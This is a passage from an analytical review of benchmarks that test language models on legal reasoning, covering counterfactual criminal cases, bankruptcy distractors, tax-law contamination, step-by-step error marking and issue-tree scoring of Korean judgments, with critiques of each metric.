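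Tests on criminal law now apply the type B idea to realistic facts. *PROSE* (2026) pairs each guilty case with an innocent version. A language model writes the innocent version and is told to change one element of the offense, keep every other material fact, and not bring in self-defense, mental disorder or any other separate doctrine. If the defendant committed the crime repeatedly, the change has to cover every act that would be enough for the charge. In the innocent version of a theft case, for example, the defendant might honestly believe that the bicycle they took was their own. A model that associates "took the bicycle" with "guilty" would get the original case right but the innocent version wrong.

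If a test changes only decisive facts, a model that changes its answer after any edit would score very well. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests changes that should not affect the outcome, such as changing the defendant's gender, paraphrasing the facts or adding an irrelevant expert opinion. The changes that should affect it include moving the amount stolen across a legal threshold and replacing intent with negligence. The data include 8,000 controlled criminal cases.

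They measure how often the answer stays the same after an irrelevant change and how often it differs after a relevant one. The second measure counts a switch from one wrong charge to another as a success, so they also check whether the model names the correct statute. They find that existing models change their answers in response to legally irrelevant details and often confuse related offenses. They also introduce their own system, which is meant to fix these faults.

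### Adding facts that do not matter

In US bankruptcy law, debtors can protect some of their property from creditors, for example up to $4,450 of a car's value. Each state has its own list of these exemptions, and which list applies depends on where the debtor lived in the 730 days before filing. Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026), in *OpenExempt*, turned the exemption laws of five states and the federal government into a program that generates cases and computes the answers. They could then vary one feature at a time and test how each change affected 13 models.

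GPT-5 identified the applicable law with an F1 of 1.00 when the story included one previous home, but only 0.69 when it included four. On a later step, matching each asset to its exemptions, it scored 0.71 when it had to identify the law itself and 0.98 when told which law applied. These final answers are enough to show that most of its mistakes on that step came from choosing the wrong law rather than misreading the exemptions.

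Servantez and colleagues also added facts that look relevant but are not. In one case, a woman spends 28 days in Arizona on a boating course without moving there, and a savings account listed under the debtor's name holds $8,150 that belongs to a 14-year-old nephew. The table shows F1 before and after they added such facts.

| Task | GPT-5 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match assets to exemptions | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.82 → 0.83 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
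| Work out the value left unprotected | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.87 → 0.84 |
| Write the best complete plan | 0.84 → 0.53 | 0.88 → 0.15 | 0.87 → 0.64 |

On the simpler tasks these models mostly disregarded the distractions. On the complete plan they did not, although the added statements were identical.

Each score in the bottom row corresponds to a whole number of fully solved cases out of 100, so a plan seems to count as either solved or not. A single mistake, such as including the nephew's savings, could therefore fail a plan that is otherwise right. GPT-5 fell from 73 to 36 and o3 from 78 to 8, but these drops don't show that the models failed to follow the case as a whole.

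Even text unrelated to law can change models' scores on legal questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes a small test that put multiple-choice legal questions between blocks of scenic description containing no legal terms or numbers. All the models were from OpenAI, but the added text sometimes raised one model's score and lowered another's. The paper focuses on people without lawyers, whose questions are likely to include many facts that sound relevant but aren't.

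### Telling precedents apart

Not all legal rules are lists of conditions. Lawyers in common-law countries also argue that an earlier case should not control the present one because the facts differ in a way that matters. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of argument into a formal exercise based on US trade secret law.

Suppose a company won an earlier case partly because it made its staff sign confidentiality agreements, and the company in the present case had no such agreements. This difference is a distinction between the two cases. The present company can play it down if it protected its secret in another effective way, perhaps by keeping the formula in a safe. If it did nothing comparable, the other side can emphasize the distinction. Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant if a lawyer could emphasize it and the opponent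 could not play it down.

In one study, models received pairs of cases with four facts each and a diagram showing which facts support which legal concerns. A program computed the correct answers. Each task had 253 questions.

| Task | Accuracy of the five reasoning models |
|---|---|
| List the distinctions | 100% |
| Say whether one distinction can be emphasized or played down | 65% to 92% |
| List all the significant distinctions | 11% to 34% |

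The last task is all-or-nothing, so small errors compound. GPT-5 scored 92% on the middle task. If its errors were independent, it would judge four distinctions in a row correctly about 72% of the time. It scored below 34% on the last task, so accumulated errors explain only part of the drop.

In one of the errors that Zhang and colleagues traced, gpt-oss-120b missed a single link in the diagram, which showed that a fact in the precedent supported the same legal issue. The model therefore called a distinction significant when it was not. Qwen3 scored 34% on the last task when it could reason at length first and 0% when it could not.

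These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The exercise also tests whether a model can follow the researchers' definitions. A practicing lawyer might well draw a different diagram of what supports what, and the models never had to find the relevant facts in a real judgment.

### Tax law and remembered answers

Researchers can rule out contamination by testing models on invented statutes. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) notes that GPT-3 made clear errors on the tax-law dataset SARA, especially with synthetic statutes. Researchers can also change the numbers in a known test, as they have now done with SARA.

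SARA is a dataset in LegalBench. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes SARA as nine sections of the US federal tax code, moderately edited to be unambiguous and self-contained, and a set of invented taxpayers. People translated all of it into the programming language Prolog, so a computer can work out every answer. Some questions ask whether a statement about a case is true, and 100 ask how much tax someone owes.

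Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (*Reasoners or Translators?*, 2026) first checked whether models recognized the dataset. They showed each model an original SARA item among close paraphrases and asked which was the original, then corrected for guessing and for a preference for certain positions. By this measure, contamination was at least 90% for Gemini 3 Pro, 67% for GPT-5.2 and 25% for GPT-4o. These figures are suggestive at best, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and a strong model might pick out the original just by noticing that the other options read like machine rewording.

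In their second, more informative experiment, they changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30%, or the numbers in the tax rules, or both, and had the Prolog program recompute the tax. The table shows how often some of the models gave exactly the right amount.

| Model | Original | New cases | New rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 74% | 75% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 76% | 77% | 74% |
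| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 72% | 77% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 61% | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 10% | 20% | 15% |

Changing both lowered scores by an average of about 9 points across all 12 models. The best models' scores fell much more on true-or-false statements that require a calculation. Gemini 3 Pro went from 99% to 75%, and GPT-5 from 98% to 73%.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination has substantially inflated reported performance. The true-or-false results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the new false statements were only about 1% to 5% away from the correct tax. Many of those "false" amounts would count as correct under LegalBench's 10% tolerance. The exact-amount results avoid this problem, but they show a modest decline, some of which may have occurred because less convenient numbers made the arithmetic harder.

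A model that had only memorized SARA's answers would have got almost none of the new amounts right. Gemini 3 Pro, the model with the highest contamination score, got about three-quarters of them right, so it must have done a good deal of calculation using the rules it was given, whatever it had also memorized.

GPT-4o's trouble was with the calculation. When Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked it only to translate the facts into Prolog and let the program apply the rules, it got 82% of the original amounts right instead of 10%, and 80% after they changed both the cases and the rules. GPT-4o could evidently read the facts of a tax case well enough, which would not have been clear from its 10% accuracy on the amounts alone.

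Rewording the cases made almost no difference on the SARA questions that involve no arithmetic. By contrast, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU's law questions fell by 19.8 points when the questions referred to things indirectly. The paper attributes this to familiarity with the original phrasing. But indirect wording can also make a question harder to understand, so 19.8 points is probably an upper estimate of familiarity's effect.

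## Checking each step of a model's written reasoning

Well-chosen cases expose a wrong rule only if somebody has thought of that rule beforehand. Reading a model's written steps can also reveal mistakes that nobody predicted, but it takes time and requires a standard to compare the steps with. A study of American civil procedure looked for false steps by comparing them with a textbook author's explanations. MSLR, the benchmark from Yu and colleagues, checked which points in official Chinese decisions a model also makes.

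### Multiple-choice questions with explained answers

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 175 questions from *The Glannon Guide to Civil Procedure*, a study guide for American law students. Each question comes with a passage that sets out the relevant rules, so a model doesn't have to remember any law. The models had to reason step by step before choosing an option. Four students marked 120 responses, 30 from each of four models, against the book's explanations of the right answers. Marking each response took 30 to 60 minutes.

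Mishra and colleagues call every step before the final choice a premise, and sort the mistakes as follows.

| Level | Mistake | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Misinterpretation | The model misreads, misapplies or leaves out part of the rules, the facts or the question |
| Premise | Factual hallucination | The model contradicts the facts or makes some up |
| Premise | Irrelevant premise | The argument does not need this step |
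| Conclusion | Right or wrong conclusion from false premises | At least one premise contains a mistake |
| Conclusion | Right or wrong conclusion from incomplete premises | The premises are true but do not fully support the conclusion |
| Conclusion | Right conclusion with hallucinated content | The model picks the right option but misquotes it |

They calculate two scores from these marks. Soundness is the share of premises without a mistake:

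$$S = \frac{\text{number of sound premises}}{\text{total number of premises}}$$

Correctness is 1 if every premise is sound and the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise. If a model writes five premises, gets one wrong, and still chooses the right option, its soundness is 0.8 and its correctness is 0, but a test that scores only the answer gives it full marks.

### Castor sues Pollux

In one question, Pollux agrees to manufacture a drug for Castor, a California company, and then refuses. Castor sues Pollux, who is also from California, in state court. Pollux replies that the drug turned out to be patented, so federal law barred him from making it without a license. He then "removes" the case, or transfers it to federal court. Was he entitled to do so?

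A defendant can remove a case to federal court if the plaintiff could have filed it there. Because both sides come from the same state, Castor could have filed there only if its case "arises under" federal law. The Supreme Court decided in *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1908) that a case arises under federal law only if the plaintiff relies on federal law. Castor relies on contract law, which is state law, and federal law comes up only in Pollux's defense. The right answer is therefore option D, that Pollux could not remove the case because it does not arise under federal law.

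One model chose D, by the following route.

| Step | What the model wrote, in short | The students' mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | This is a contract dispute between two California companies | Factual hallucination, because Pollux is a person |
| 2 | Federal courts can hear cases arising under federal law, and Pollux has raised a federal issue | Correct |
| 3 | Removal is for state court cases that federal courts could have heard originally | Correct |
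| 4 | Castor filed in state court and not in federal court, so Pollux cannot remove the case | Misinterpretation |
| 5 | The answer is D | Right conclusion from false premises |

Step 4 is a serious mistake. Removal is for cases that plaintiffs have filed in state court, so by this reasoning no defendant could ever remove a case. If Castor had sued under a federal statute, Pollux could normally have removed the case, and the same reasoning would have given the wrong answer. Calling Pollux a company is also a mistake, but it doesn't affect the result. Soundness counts the two mistakes equally and gives the response 0.5.

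The students also made a mistake in their note on step 4, which describes Castor's claim as a tort although it is for breach of contract.

### How many right answers had flawed reasons

After the students had marked their sample, Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o mark all 175 responses from each of five models, including its own.

| Marked by | Model | Soundness | Accuracy | Correctness | Share of right answers with a flaw |
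|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Students | Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 38% |
| Students | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 30% |
| Students | GPT-4-turbo | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 42% |
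| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 40% |

The students' scores imply that 15 of the 49 right answers (31%) had flawed reasoning. A separate count in the paper gives 13 of 48, and in three of those 13 the only flaw was that the model misquoted the option it chose. As in LegalBench, the gap between right answers and sound reasoning was smallest for the strongest model, GPT-4-turbo, which had flawed reasoning in 3 of its 18 right answers.

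The students' marks also give some support to answer-only scoring. Of the 68 responses the students classified as drawing a conclusion from false premises, 59 reached a wrong conclusion, so checking the answer alone would have caught 87% of them. The true figure may be lower, because the students knew the right answers and had more reason to look for mistakes when the model's answer was wrong.

The models score much lower under GPT-4o's marking, and false alarms probably explain some of the difference. On the steps that the students had also marked, GPT-4o caught 115 of 132 mistakes but also objected to 44 of the 405 steps that the students had passed. A single false alarm reduces a response's correctness to 0. GPT-4o passed only 12 of the 16 GPT-4-turbo responses that the students found flawless. If it failed a quarter of all flawless responses and never passed a flawed one, GPT-4-turbo's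 real correctness would be about 0.56, and the share of its right answers with a flaw would be 23%, not 42%. Sixteen responses are very few to base this correction on, but it shows how sensitive the headline result is to the grader.

One of GPT-4o's objections seems mistaken. Marla, who is from Montana, moves to Denver for a two-year hair styling course. She isn't sure she wants to be a stylist, and afterwards she might look for work in Denver or somewhere else. Her legal home, or domicile, is the last state where she lived with the intent to remain indefinitely, meaning without definite plans to leave, so it is Colorado. The response chose Colorado but called Marla's intent "somewhat ambiguous", and GPT-4o marked this as a misinterpretation. But Mishra and colleagues also describe her plans as ambiguous when they explain why Colorado is right.

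Mishra and colleagues conclude that models often reach right answers through superficial patterns rather than "genuine reasoning". The marks don't establish this, because they cover only what the models wrote. As a remedy, the researchers tried describing the common mistakes in the prompt, but they reported only that accuracy rose by up to about 4 points, so we don't know whether the reasoning improved.

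All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with current ones. The closest newer evidence points the other way. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on German law, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. German law students learn to state a rule, define its elements, match each element to the facts and then conclude. An automatic grader marked the outcome and the matching of rule to facts separately. The two marks were closely linked, and systems rarely reached the right decision through flawed reasoning or the wrong one through sound reasoning.

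But the grading may account for some of that link. Under the instructions for the short yes-or-no questions, a wrong decision severely limits the total, even if parts of the reasoning are plausible. The same grader also awards both marks in one reply, with access to the reference solution, so its judgment of the outcome could easily affect the reasoning mark. It would be useful to have a grader mark the reasoning with the conclusion removed.

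### Insider trading decisions as a 43-field form

For MSLR, Yu and colleagues collected 1,389 documents on insider trading that China's securities regulator, top prosecutor's office and supreme court issued between 2005 and 2024. A professor and two doctoral students worked out the usual course of reasoning in these decisions and turned it into a form. After two weeks of training, master's students filled in the form for more than 900 decisions, with two working independently on each and a third settling their differences. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then helped complete the set, and legal experts reviewed each of its entries.

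The result is 59,771 labels, about 43 per decision, which Yu and colleagues describe as steps of reasoning. But a "step" in MSLR is an entry in a form and need not involve any inference. Some of the published form's 43 fields record parts of a legal analysis, such as when the inside information came into existence, how the trader learned of it and which provisions apply. Others record the case number, the document's title and the trader's level of education.

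To test a model, Yu and colleagues give it the facts of a case and ask for a full analysis. IRAC Recall measures how much of the reference the analysis contains:

$$\text{IRAC Recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{O_i}{R_i}$$

*N* is the number of cases, *Rᵢ* is the number of fields in the reference for case *i*, and *Oᵢ* is the number of those fields the model matches. If the reference has 25 fields and the model matches 16, its recall for that case is 64%.

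Scoring uses 25 fields. Fourteen need an exact match, including the trader's name, gender and year of birth, the dates of the trades and the amount of the fine. The other 11 are descriptions. A program converts the model's description and the reference description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and accepts the model's version if the lists have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, where the maximum is 1. Perhaps six or seven of the fields require a legal judgment. The form also has a field for the trader's objections, where one would expect to find most of the argument, but it does not count toward the score.

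IRAC Recall also does not penalize false statements that the model adds. Soundness works like precision. A model could raise its recall by writing down every fact in the case, and could raise its soundness by saying very little. Neither study reports both measures for the same responses.

Comparing a model with a single reference also penalizes valid alternatives. IRAC Recall accepts the steps in any order, but their content has to match the reference. In one case, an official named Qu bought shares in a company on December 11, 2007, a week before the company announced a venture that Qu knew about through work. One could argue that the inside information came into existence in March, when the company first reported its plan, or later, when the plan was firmer. The reference has only one date, so a model that gives a different date gets no credit for that field, even if its reasoning supports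 that date.

### Coherent analyses with missing fields

The second measure, LLM Score, comes from a language model that grades each analysis A, B or C. An A means the analysis is complete and rigorous, a B means it is reasonable but has gaps, and a C means it is disorganized, unjustified or legally wrong.

An A is worth one point, a B half a point and a C nothing. If *a* of the *N* analyses get an A and *b* get a B, the average is:

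$$\text{LLM Score} = \frac{a + b/2}{N}$$

The table gives both measures, as percentages, for 8 of the 19 models. The last two columns show the results for a prompt that also specified which path the model should follow.

| Model | IRAC Recall | LLM Score | IRAC Recall, prescribed path | LLM Score, prescribed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.49 | 69.69 | 70.08 | 55.51 |
| GPT-4o | 66.06 | 68.47 | 71.78 | 88.98 |
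| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.81 | 94.82 | 58.61 | 62.71 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.74 | 93.70 | 55.54 | 59.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.66 | 79.99 | 62.30 | 68.11 |
| GPT-4 | 63.99 | 61.09 | 66.46 | 70.99 |
| o3-mini | 63.55 | 82.87 | 67.37 | 84.52 |
| Lawyer-LLM | 45.86 | 27.65 | 52.56 | 65.15 |

With the standard prompt, o1-mini had the highest recall but came only sixth on LLM Score, while DeepSeek-R1 scored almost 95 on coherence but included only about two-thirds of the reference. Yu and colleagues take such gaps to mean that the reasoning looks coherent but often departs from the structure of real legal decisions. They may be right, but low recall could also reflect the omission of details that a good analysis doesn't need, such as the trader's year of birth in an insider trading case. Yu and colleagues also give no score for human lawyers, so a recall of 66% could be poor or about what a competent lawyer would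 get.

The grades have problems too, although they matched those of legal experts on about 88% of a sample. Yu and colleagues name DeepSeek-R1 as the grader in one place and DeepSeek-V3 in another, so either way a DeepSeek model gave the top score to a DeepSeek model. An analysis must cover six stages to earn an A, including the trader's illegal gains. In Qu's case, DeepSeek-R1's analysis with the standard prompt got an A, even though Yu and colleagues note in their own comparison that it did not calculate the gains.

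The MSLR paper also calls its benchmark free of contamination because the documents share almost no wording with the training data of Lawyer LLaMA, a Chinese legal model. That comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 saw the documents in training, and they could have, since the documents come from official bodies' public platforms.

MSLR's main results don't report outcome accuracy separately, so they can't be used to measure how often a model gives bad reasons for a right answer. The amount of the fine is one of 25 fields and counts as much as the trader's gender. A separate outcome score might not have added much. The form has fields for illegal gains and fines, which suggests that most of these decisions went against the trader, so a model that always answered "liable" would probably score well.

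The benchmark also covers only one field of law, in which many cases depend on the same few questions. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares models' reasoning with the court's in 254 guiding cases from China's supreme court. This set is much smaller but isn't limited to one field.

### Telling a model how experts reason

The prescribed path in the table has six stages: how the inside information arose, when the trader learned of it, the trades, the illegal gains, the applicable law and the penalty. Legal experts derived this path from real cases. The path raised LLM Score for 11 of the 19 models, including all four trained specially on legal texts. It lowered the score for the other eight, including five of the seven built to reason at length. QwQ-32B lost 33.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 32.1.

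These losses are surprising because the grader's instructions list the same six stages, so the prompt in effect gave the models the grading criteria. A quirk of the grader can't fully explain the losses, because QwQ-32B's recall, which a program calculates without the grader, also fell, by 10.2 points.

Yu and colleagues think that the imposed structure interferes with the way these models already reason and leads them to misapply provisions and invent content. Qu's case fits this explanation. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-R1 cited the version of the Securities Law that applied in 2007. With the prescribed path, it cited articles from the 2019 version, which did not exist when Qu bought the shares, and the grader gave the answer a C. But this is one case, and a model could pick the wrong version of a law for many reasons.

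Yu and colleagues also had the models plan their own path and then follow it, and report better results than with the experts' path. The models' paths varied but consistently covered seven core legal elements. If models can produce good analyses by different paths, a benchmark that rewards resemblance to one path will underrate some of those analyses.

### What can be wrong with a step

Of the 131 mistakes that Mishra and colleagues' students marked in premises, 115 were misinterpretations. A category this broad isn't much help in fixing a model, and later work makes finer distinctions. *LEGO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways legal reasoning goes wrong: skipping an exception, treating an unmet prerequisite as met, and inferring a condition from its legal effect. In one of its examples, a case mentions transport so often that a model may hold the transport company liable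 to someone who has no contract with it.

*LegalScope* (2026), which covers real Chinese cases, reports fluent answers that cite plausible rules but rely on an over-broad rule, leave out a condition or assume facts that the prompt never gave. In a dispute over whether to repeat an expert appraisal, models invented details about the appraisal, but their answers still kept most of their marks for citations and argument.

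Steps can also be missing or out of order. *PLawBench* (2026) found wrongly ordered reasoning in all six models it examined and missing steps in five of them, though it records only whether each problem occurred, not how often. Order is partly a matter of convention. Nagl and colleagues explain that German students must put the conclusion last, while German judges state the result first. *LexReward* (2026) sensibly tests whether each step comes after the steps it depends on and ignores differences of style.

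A legal analysis can also include every expected step and still be weak. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 nearly always went through the expected steps in human rights cases, but how thoroughly it did so varied more. Nagl and colleagues describe a similar failure among the strongest systems, which sometimes wrote more than 2,000 words but earned at most half marks for applying the rules to the facts. Weaker systems more often wrote well-organized analyses based on the wrong rules.

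A grader's overall impression can differ from a count of mistakes. Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, had law students rate plain-language explanations of 60 articles of Vietnamese law and then list the mistakes in them. Claude 3 Opus had the highest rating for legal accuracy, 4.71 out of 5, but the most mistakes, 196 across 120 explanations. This might be because its explanations were longer or more ambitious. The task was to simplify a law rather than argue a case, so the result is only indirect evidence about legal reasoning.

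*LegalReasoner* (2025) scores each step for correctness, progress and "potential". To measure potential, it has a model finish the reasoning from that step several times and counts how often the result matches the court's decision. On that measure alone, the false step in Castor's case could score well, because it leads to the right answer. *LegalReasoner* therefore gives each step the lowest of its three scores instead of their average, so a step that leads to the right decision still scores badly if it misstates the law.

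## Comparing models' reasoning with court judgments

MSLR's form fits few cases other than insider trading. But judges explain their decisions in every field of law, so a judgment already contains an expert's analysis of its case. Researchers who can break judgments into parts automatically don't have to pay lawyers to write reference reasoning. Two studies from 2026 use judgments to grade reasoning in legal judgment prediction, the task of predicting a court's decision from the facts of a case. Their results appear at first to conflict. In Korean civil and administrative cases, models that decided the intermediate questions correctly usually got the result right too. In European cases on freedom of expression, the quality of a model's analysis seemed unrelated to whether its prediction was right.

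### Judgments as trees of issues

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2026) presents LEGIT, a dataset built from 24,406 Korean district court judgments. About 73% are civil cases, including disputes over loans, building work and insurance. The rest are administrative cases, such as challenges to tax bills. Lee and colleagues wanted cases with only one legally correct result, so they removed judgments containing phrases such as "negligence rate" or "compensation for pain and suffering", which suggest that the judge had some discretion.

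Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then summarized the facts of each judgment and arranged the court's reasoning as a tree. The root contains the plaintiff's demand and the court's final order. The issues are below it, each with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion, and an issue may split into smaller ones that help decide it. The median case has seven issues. Lee and colleagues checked and corrected by hand the 300 cases they use for testing, and kept the other 24,106 for training models.

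A model under test sees the facts and the plaintiff's demand and has to reason its way to the order. A second model goes through the tree and marks whether the response covers each issue and, if so, whether it reaches the court's conclusion. For a case with *N* issues below the root, the score is:

$$\text{LEGIT score} = 5R + \frac{2}{N}C + \frac{3}{N}D$$

*R* is 1 if the predicted order is right and 0 if it is wrong. *C* is the number of issues the response covers, and *D* is the number of those it decides as the court did. The right order earns 5 points, each covered issue earns 2/*N*, and each covered issue with the right conclusion earns another 3/*N*, for a maximum of 10.

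Nearly every item is a point the court had to decide, so this is a better measure of legal analysis than MSLR's list of fields, which includes the trader's gender. It also leaves the grader less room for interpretation, and Korean lawyers who marked a sample issue by issue agreed closely.

### A rice cake and an insurance claim

One of the cases concerns a person who died in April 2014 and lay on the floor with a rice cake in their mouth. The beneficiaries of a life insurance contract sued the insurer for 54 million won, but the contract covered only sudden, fortuitous and external accidents. A paramedic's notes mentioned choking, while the post-mortem report gave the cause of death as "undetermined". An ex-husband testified that the deceased drank frequently and had fainted several times after drinking. The court dismissed the claim because the beneficiaries had not proved that choking was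 the cause of death.

Lee and colleagues use this case to show how the scoring works.

| Issue | The court's conclusion | The example response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The insurer has to pay | No | Covered and right |
| 1.1. The death was a sudden and fortuitous accident | Yes | Not covered |
| 1.2. The cause was choking, which is external | Not sufficiently proved | Covered and right |

The response also predicts the right order, so it gets 5 points for that. It covers two of the three issues and decides both correctly:

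$$5 + \frac{2}{3} \times 2 + \frac{3}{3} \times 2 \approx 8.33$$

The figure in the paper prints 8.67, because it gives 1.67 points for coverage where the formula gives 1.33.

Lee and colleagues also show how three real models answered. GPT-4.1 covered every issue and correctly predicted that the claim would fail. OpenAI's o3 also covered every issue, but it relied on the paramedic's notes and concluded that the cause was choking and that the insurer had to pay. EXAONE 3.5 7.8B, a small Korean model, did not mention the three conditions. It wrote that an undetermined death can generally count as an accident, and it also concluded that the insurer had to pay.

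A test that scored only the order would give both o3 and EXAONE zero. LEGIT gives o3 2 points for covering all the issues and possibly another for issue 1.1, while EXAONE gets 0.67 for covering one. The two models also need different fixes. EXAONE didn't use the legal test, and may not have learned it, which Lee and colleagues call a decomposition error. o3 used the test but misjudged the evidence, which they call a deduction error. o3's mistake is more understandable, since a rice cake in the mouth does suggest choking.

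### Half the points for the order

LEGIT still gives 5 of its 10 points for the outcome because Lee and colleagues consider accurately predicting the final order the fundamental goal of judgment prediction. They give more weight to reaching the correct conclusion on an issue than to mentioning it, because a model can mention an issue without understanding it well.

The weighting makes the total a poor measure of reasoning, though it makes sense for ranking tools that predict judgments. A model that wrote only "All claims are dismissed" would get at least 5 points in the insurance case. A response with a wrong order can get at most 5, however good its analysis.

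In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, an insolvent company owed a builder 78 million won. The company's only real asset was 108 million won that the operator of a building had promised it. The company and the operator then agreed to deduct the company's unpaid rent from that sum, which in effect paid the operator ahead of the other creditors. The builder asked the court to cancel the agreement and order the operator to pay the 78 million. The court canceled the agreement but refused to order the payment, because the company, not the operator, owed the builder money.

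Two models wrongly predicted that the operator would have to pay. Gemini 2.5 Flash covered six of the seven issues and decided four correctly, including all three conditions for canceling the agreement, and scored 3.43. EXAONE 3.5 32B covered four issues and decided one correctly. The paper reports EXAONE's score as 1.29, although the fractions printed beside it add up to 1.57. With either figure, LEGIT separates Gemini's mostly sound analysis from EXAONE's thin one, whereas answer-only scoring would mark both wrong. Gemini still scores lower than a lucky guess at the outcome would.

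Gemini missed one issue, the operator's argument that the builder had sued too late. Lee and colleagues tell models to consider possible defenses but leave the parties' arguments out of the input. Coverage therefore depends partly on how well a model analyzes the facts and partly on how well it guesses which arguments the lawyers made.

LEGIT also doesn't penalize false statements unrelated to the listed issues, and it doesn't check citations. Lee and colleagues left citations out because courts can cite many precedents for the same rule. They found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers cited for a single rule on canceling such agreements, though each judgment cited only one or two.

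### Where the points came from

GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 12 models, averaging 5.71 out of 10, and Gemma 3 4B scored lowest, averaging 4.02.

| Part of the score | GPT-4.1 | Maximum | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right order | 2.74 | 5 | 55% |
| Issues covered | 1.42 | 2 | 71% |
| Issues covered and correctly decided | 1.55 | 3 | 52% |

GPT-4.1 covered about 7 in 10 of the issues in the courts' judgments and decided about 5 in 10 correctly, so it reached the wrong conclusion on roughly a quarter of the issues it covered. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

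The 55% figure is hard to judge because Lee and colleagues report neither a majority-class baseline nor how well lawyers would do with the same facts. An order counts as right only if it matches the court's, including the amount of money, so a lucky guess is less likely than on a yes-or-no question. But many orders simply dismiss the claim. If half the test cases ended in dismissal, a program that always predicted dismissal would earn 2.5 points for orders, almost as many as GPT-4.1.

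Gemini 2.0 Flash came second with 5.56, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote the summaries and the first version of the trees and graded all the responses.

Some of the errors came from not knowing the relevant law. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the statutes and precedents that the court had cited, its average rose to 6.98 and its share of correct orders rose from 55% to 66%. This gave the model a little too much help, because the court's citations also hint at which issues mattered. Even so, about a third of the orders were wrong.

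### Right conclusions from wrong sub-conclusions

The trees allow a more direct test of whether models are more often right when their reasons are good. For issues that split into smaller ones, Lee and colleagues checked how often models decided the larger issue correctly, depending on how they had handled the smaller ones. The table includes only larger issues that the model's response covered.

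| Model | All covered smaller issues right | At least one covered smaller issue wrong | No smaller issue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

All four models did worse when they got a smaller issue wrong than when they skipped the smaller issues. A model that skips them can still be right by luck or from a general impression of the case, but one that wrongly decides that choking caused the death will normally conclude that the insurer has to pay.

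The column for wrong smaller issues also shows that when GPT-4.1 got at least one of these issues wrong, it still decided the larger one correctly about a third of the time. Answer-only scoring misses these mistakes. Some may have been harmless, since a claim can fail for several independent reasons. In other cases the wrong step should have led to the wrong conclusion, but the model reached the right one anyway.

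Lee and colleagues also compare each response's points for issues with whether it predicted the right order. For the four models they plot, responses that covered the issues better and reached more correct conclusions predicted the right order much more often. They write that this suggests a causal effect of the reasoning on the answer, but that goes further than the evidence allows.

Part of the link comes from the scoring itself. In the insurance case, issue 1 is whether the insurer has to pay, which is almost the same question as the order. A model that predicts dismissal will normally get issue 1 right, and that is worth 1.67 of the 5 points for issues. Hard cases could also lead to mistakes on both the issues and the order without one causing the other. A model that chose the result first and then wrote sub-conclusions to match would produce the same pattern.

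A training experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. Lee and colleagues trained two copies of Gemma 3 4B, rewarding one with the full LEGIT score and the other only for correct orders. Before training, the model scored 4.0 points on the whole test. The copy trained on the full score reached about 4.8, and the other reached 4.3. The full-score copy also predicted more orders correctly, improving from 36% to 52%, even though the other copy was rewarded for nothing else.

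This is good evidence that rewarding correct intermediate conclusions can improve a model's answers. It doesn't prove that the model used those conclusions to reach its answers, because the improvement could also come from the extra feedback that a reward with many parts gives per case, compared with a reward for the order alone. Lee and colleagues ran each version only once, on a small model. The better copy also covered fewer issues than the model did before training. Lee and colleagues think it learned to leave out the doubtful ones, because a wrong sub-conclusion lowers the reward more than a missing one.

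### Freedom of expression in four steps

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* tests GPT-5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. One of its four researchers, Ilias Chalkidis, also led the work on LexGLUE, which includes cases from the same court but scores only the labels.

All the cases concern Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The Court decides them in four steps:

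1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression?
2. Did the interference have a basis in law?
3. Did it pursue one of the aims that Article 10 allows, such as preventing crime?
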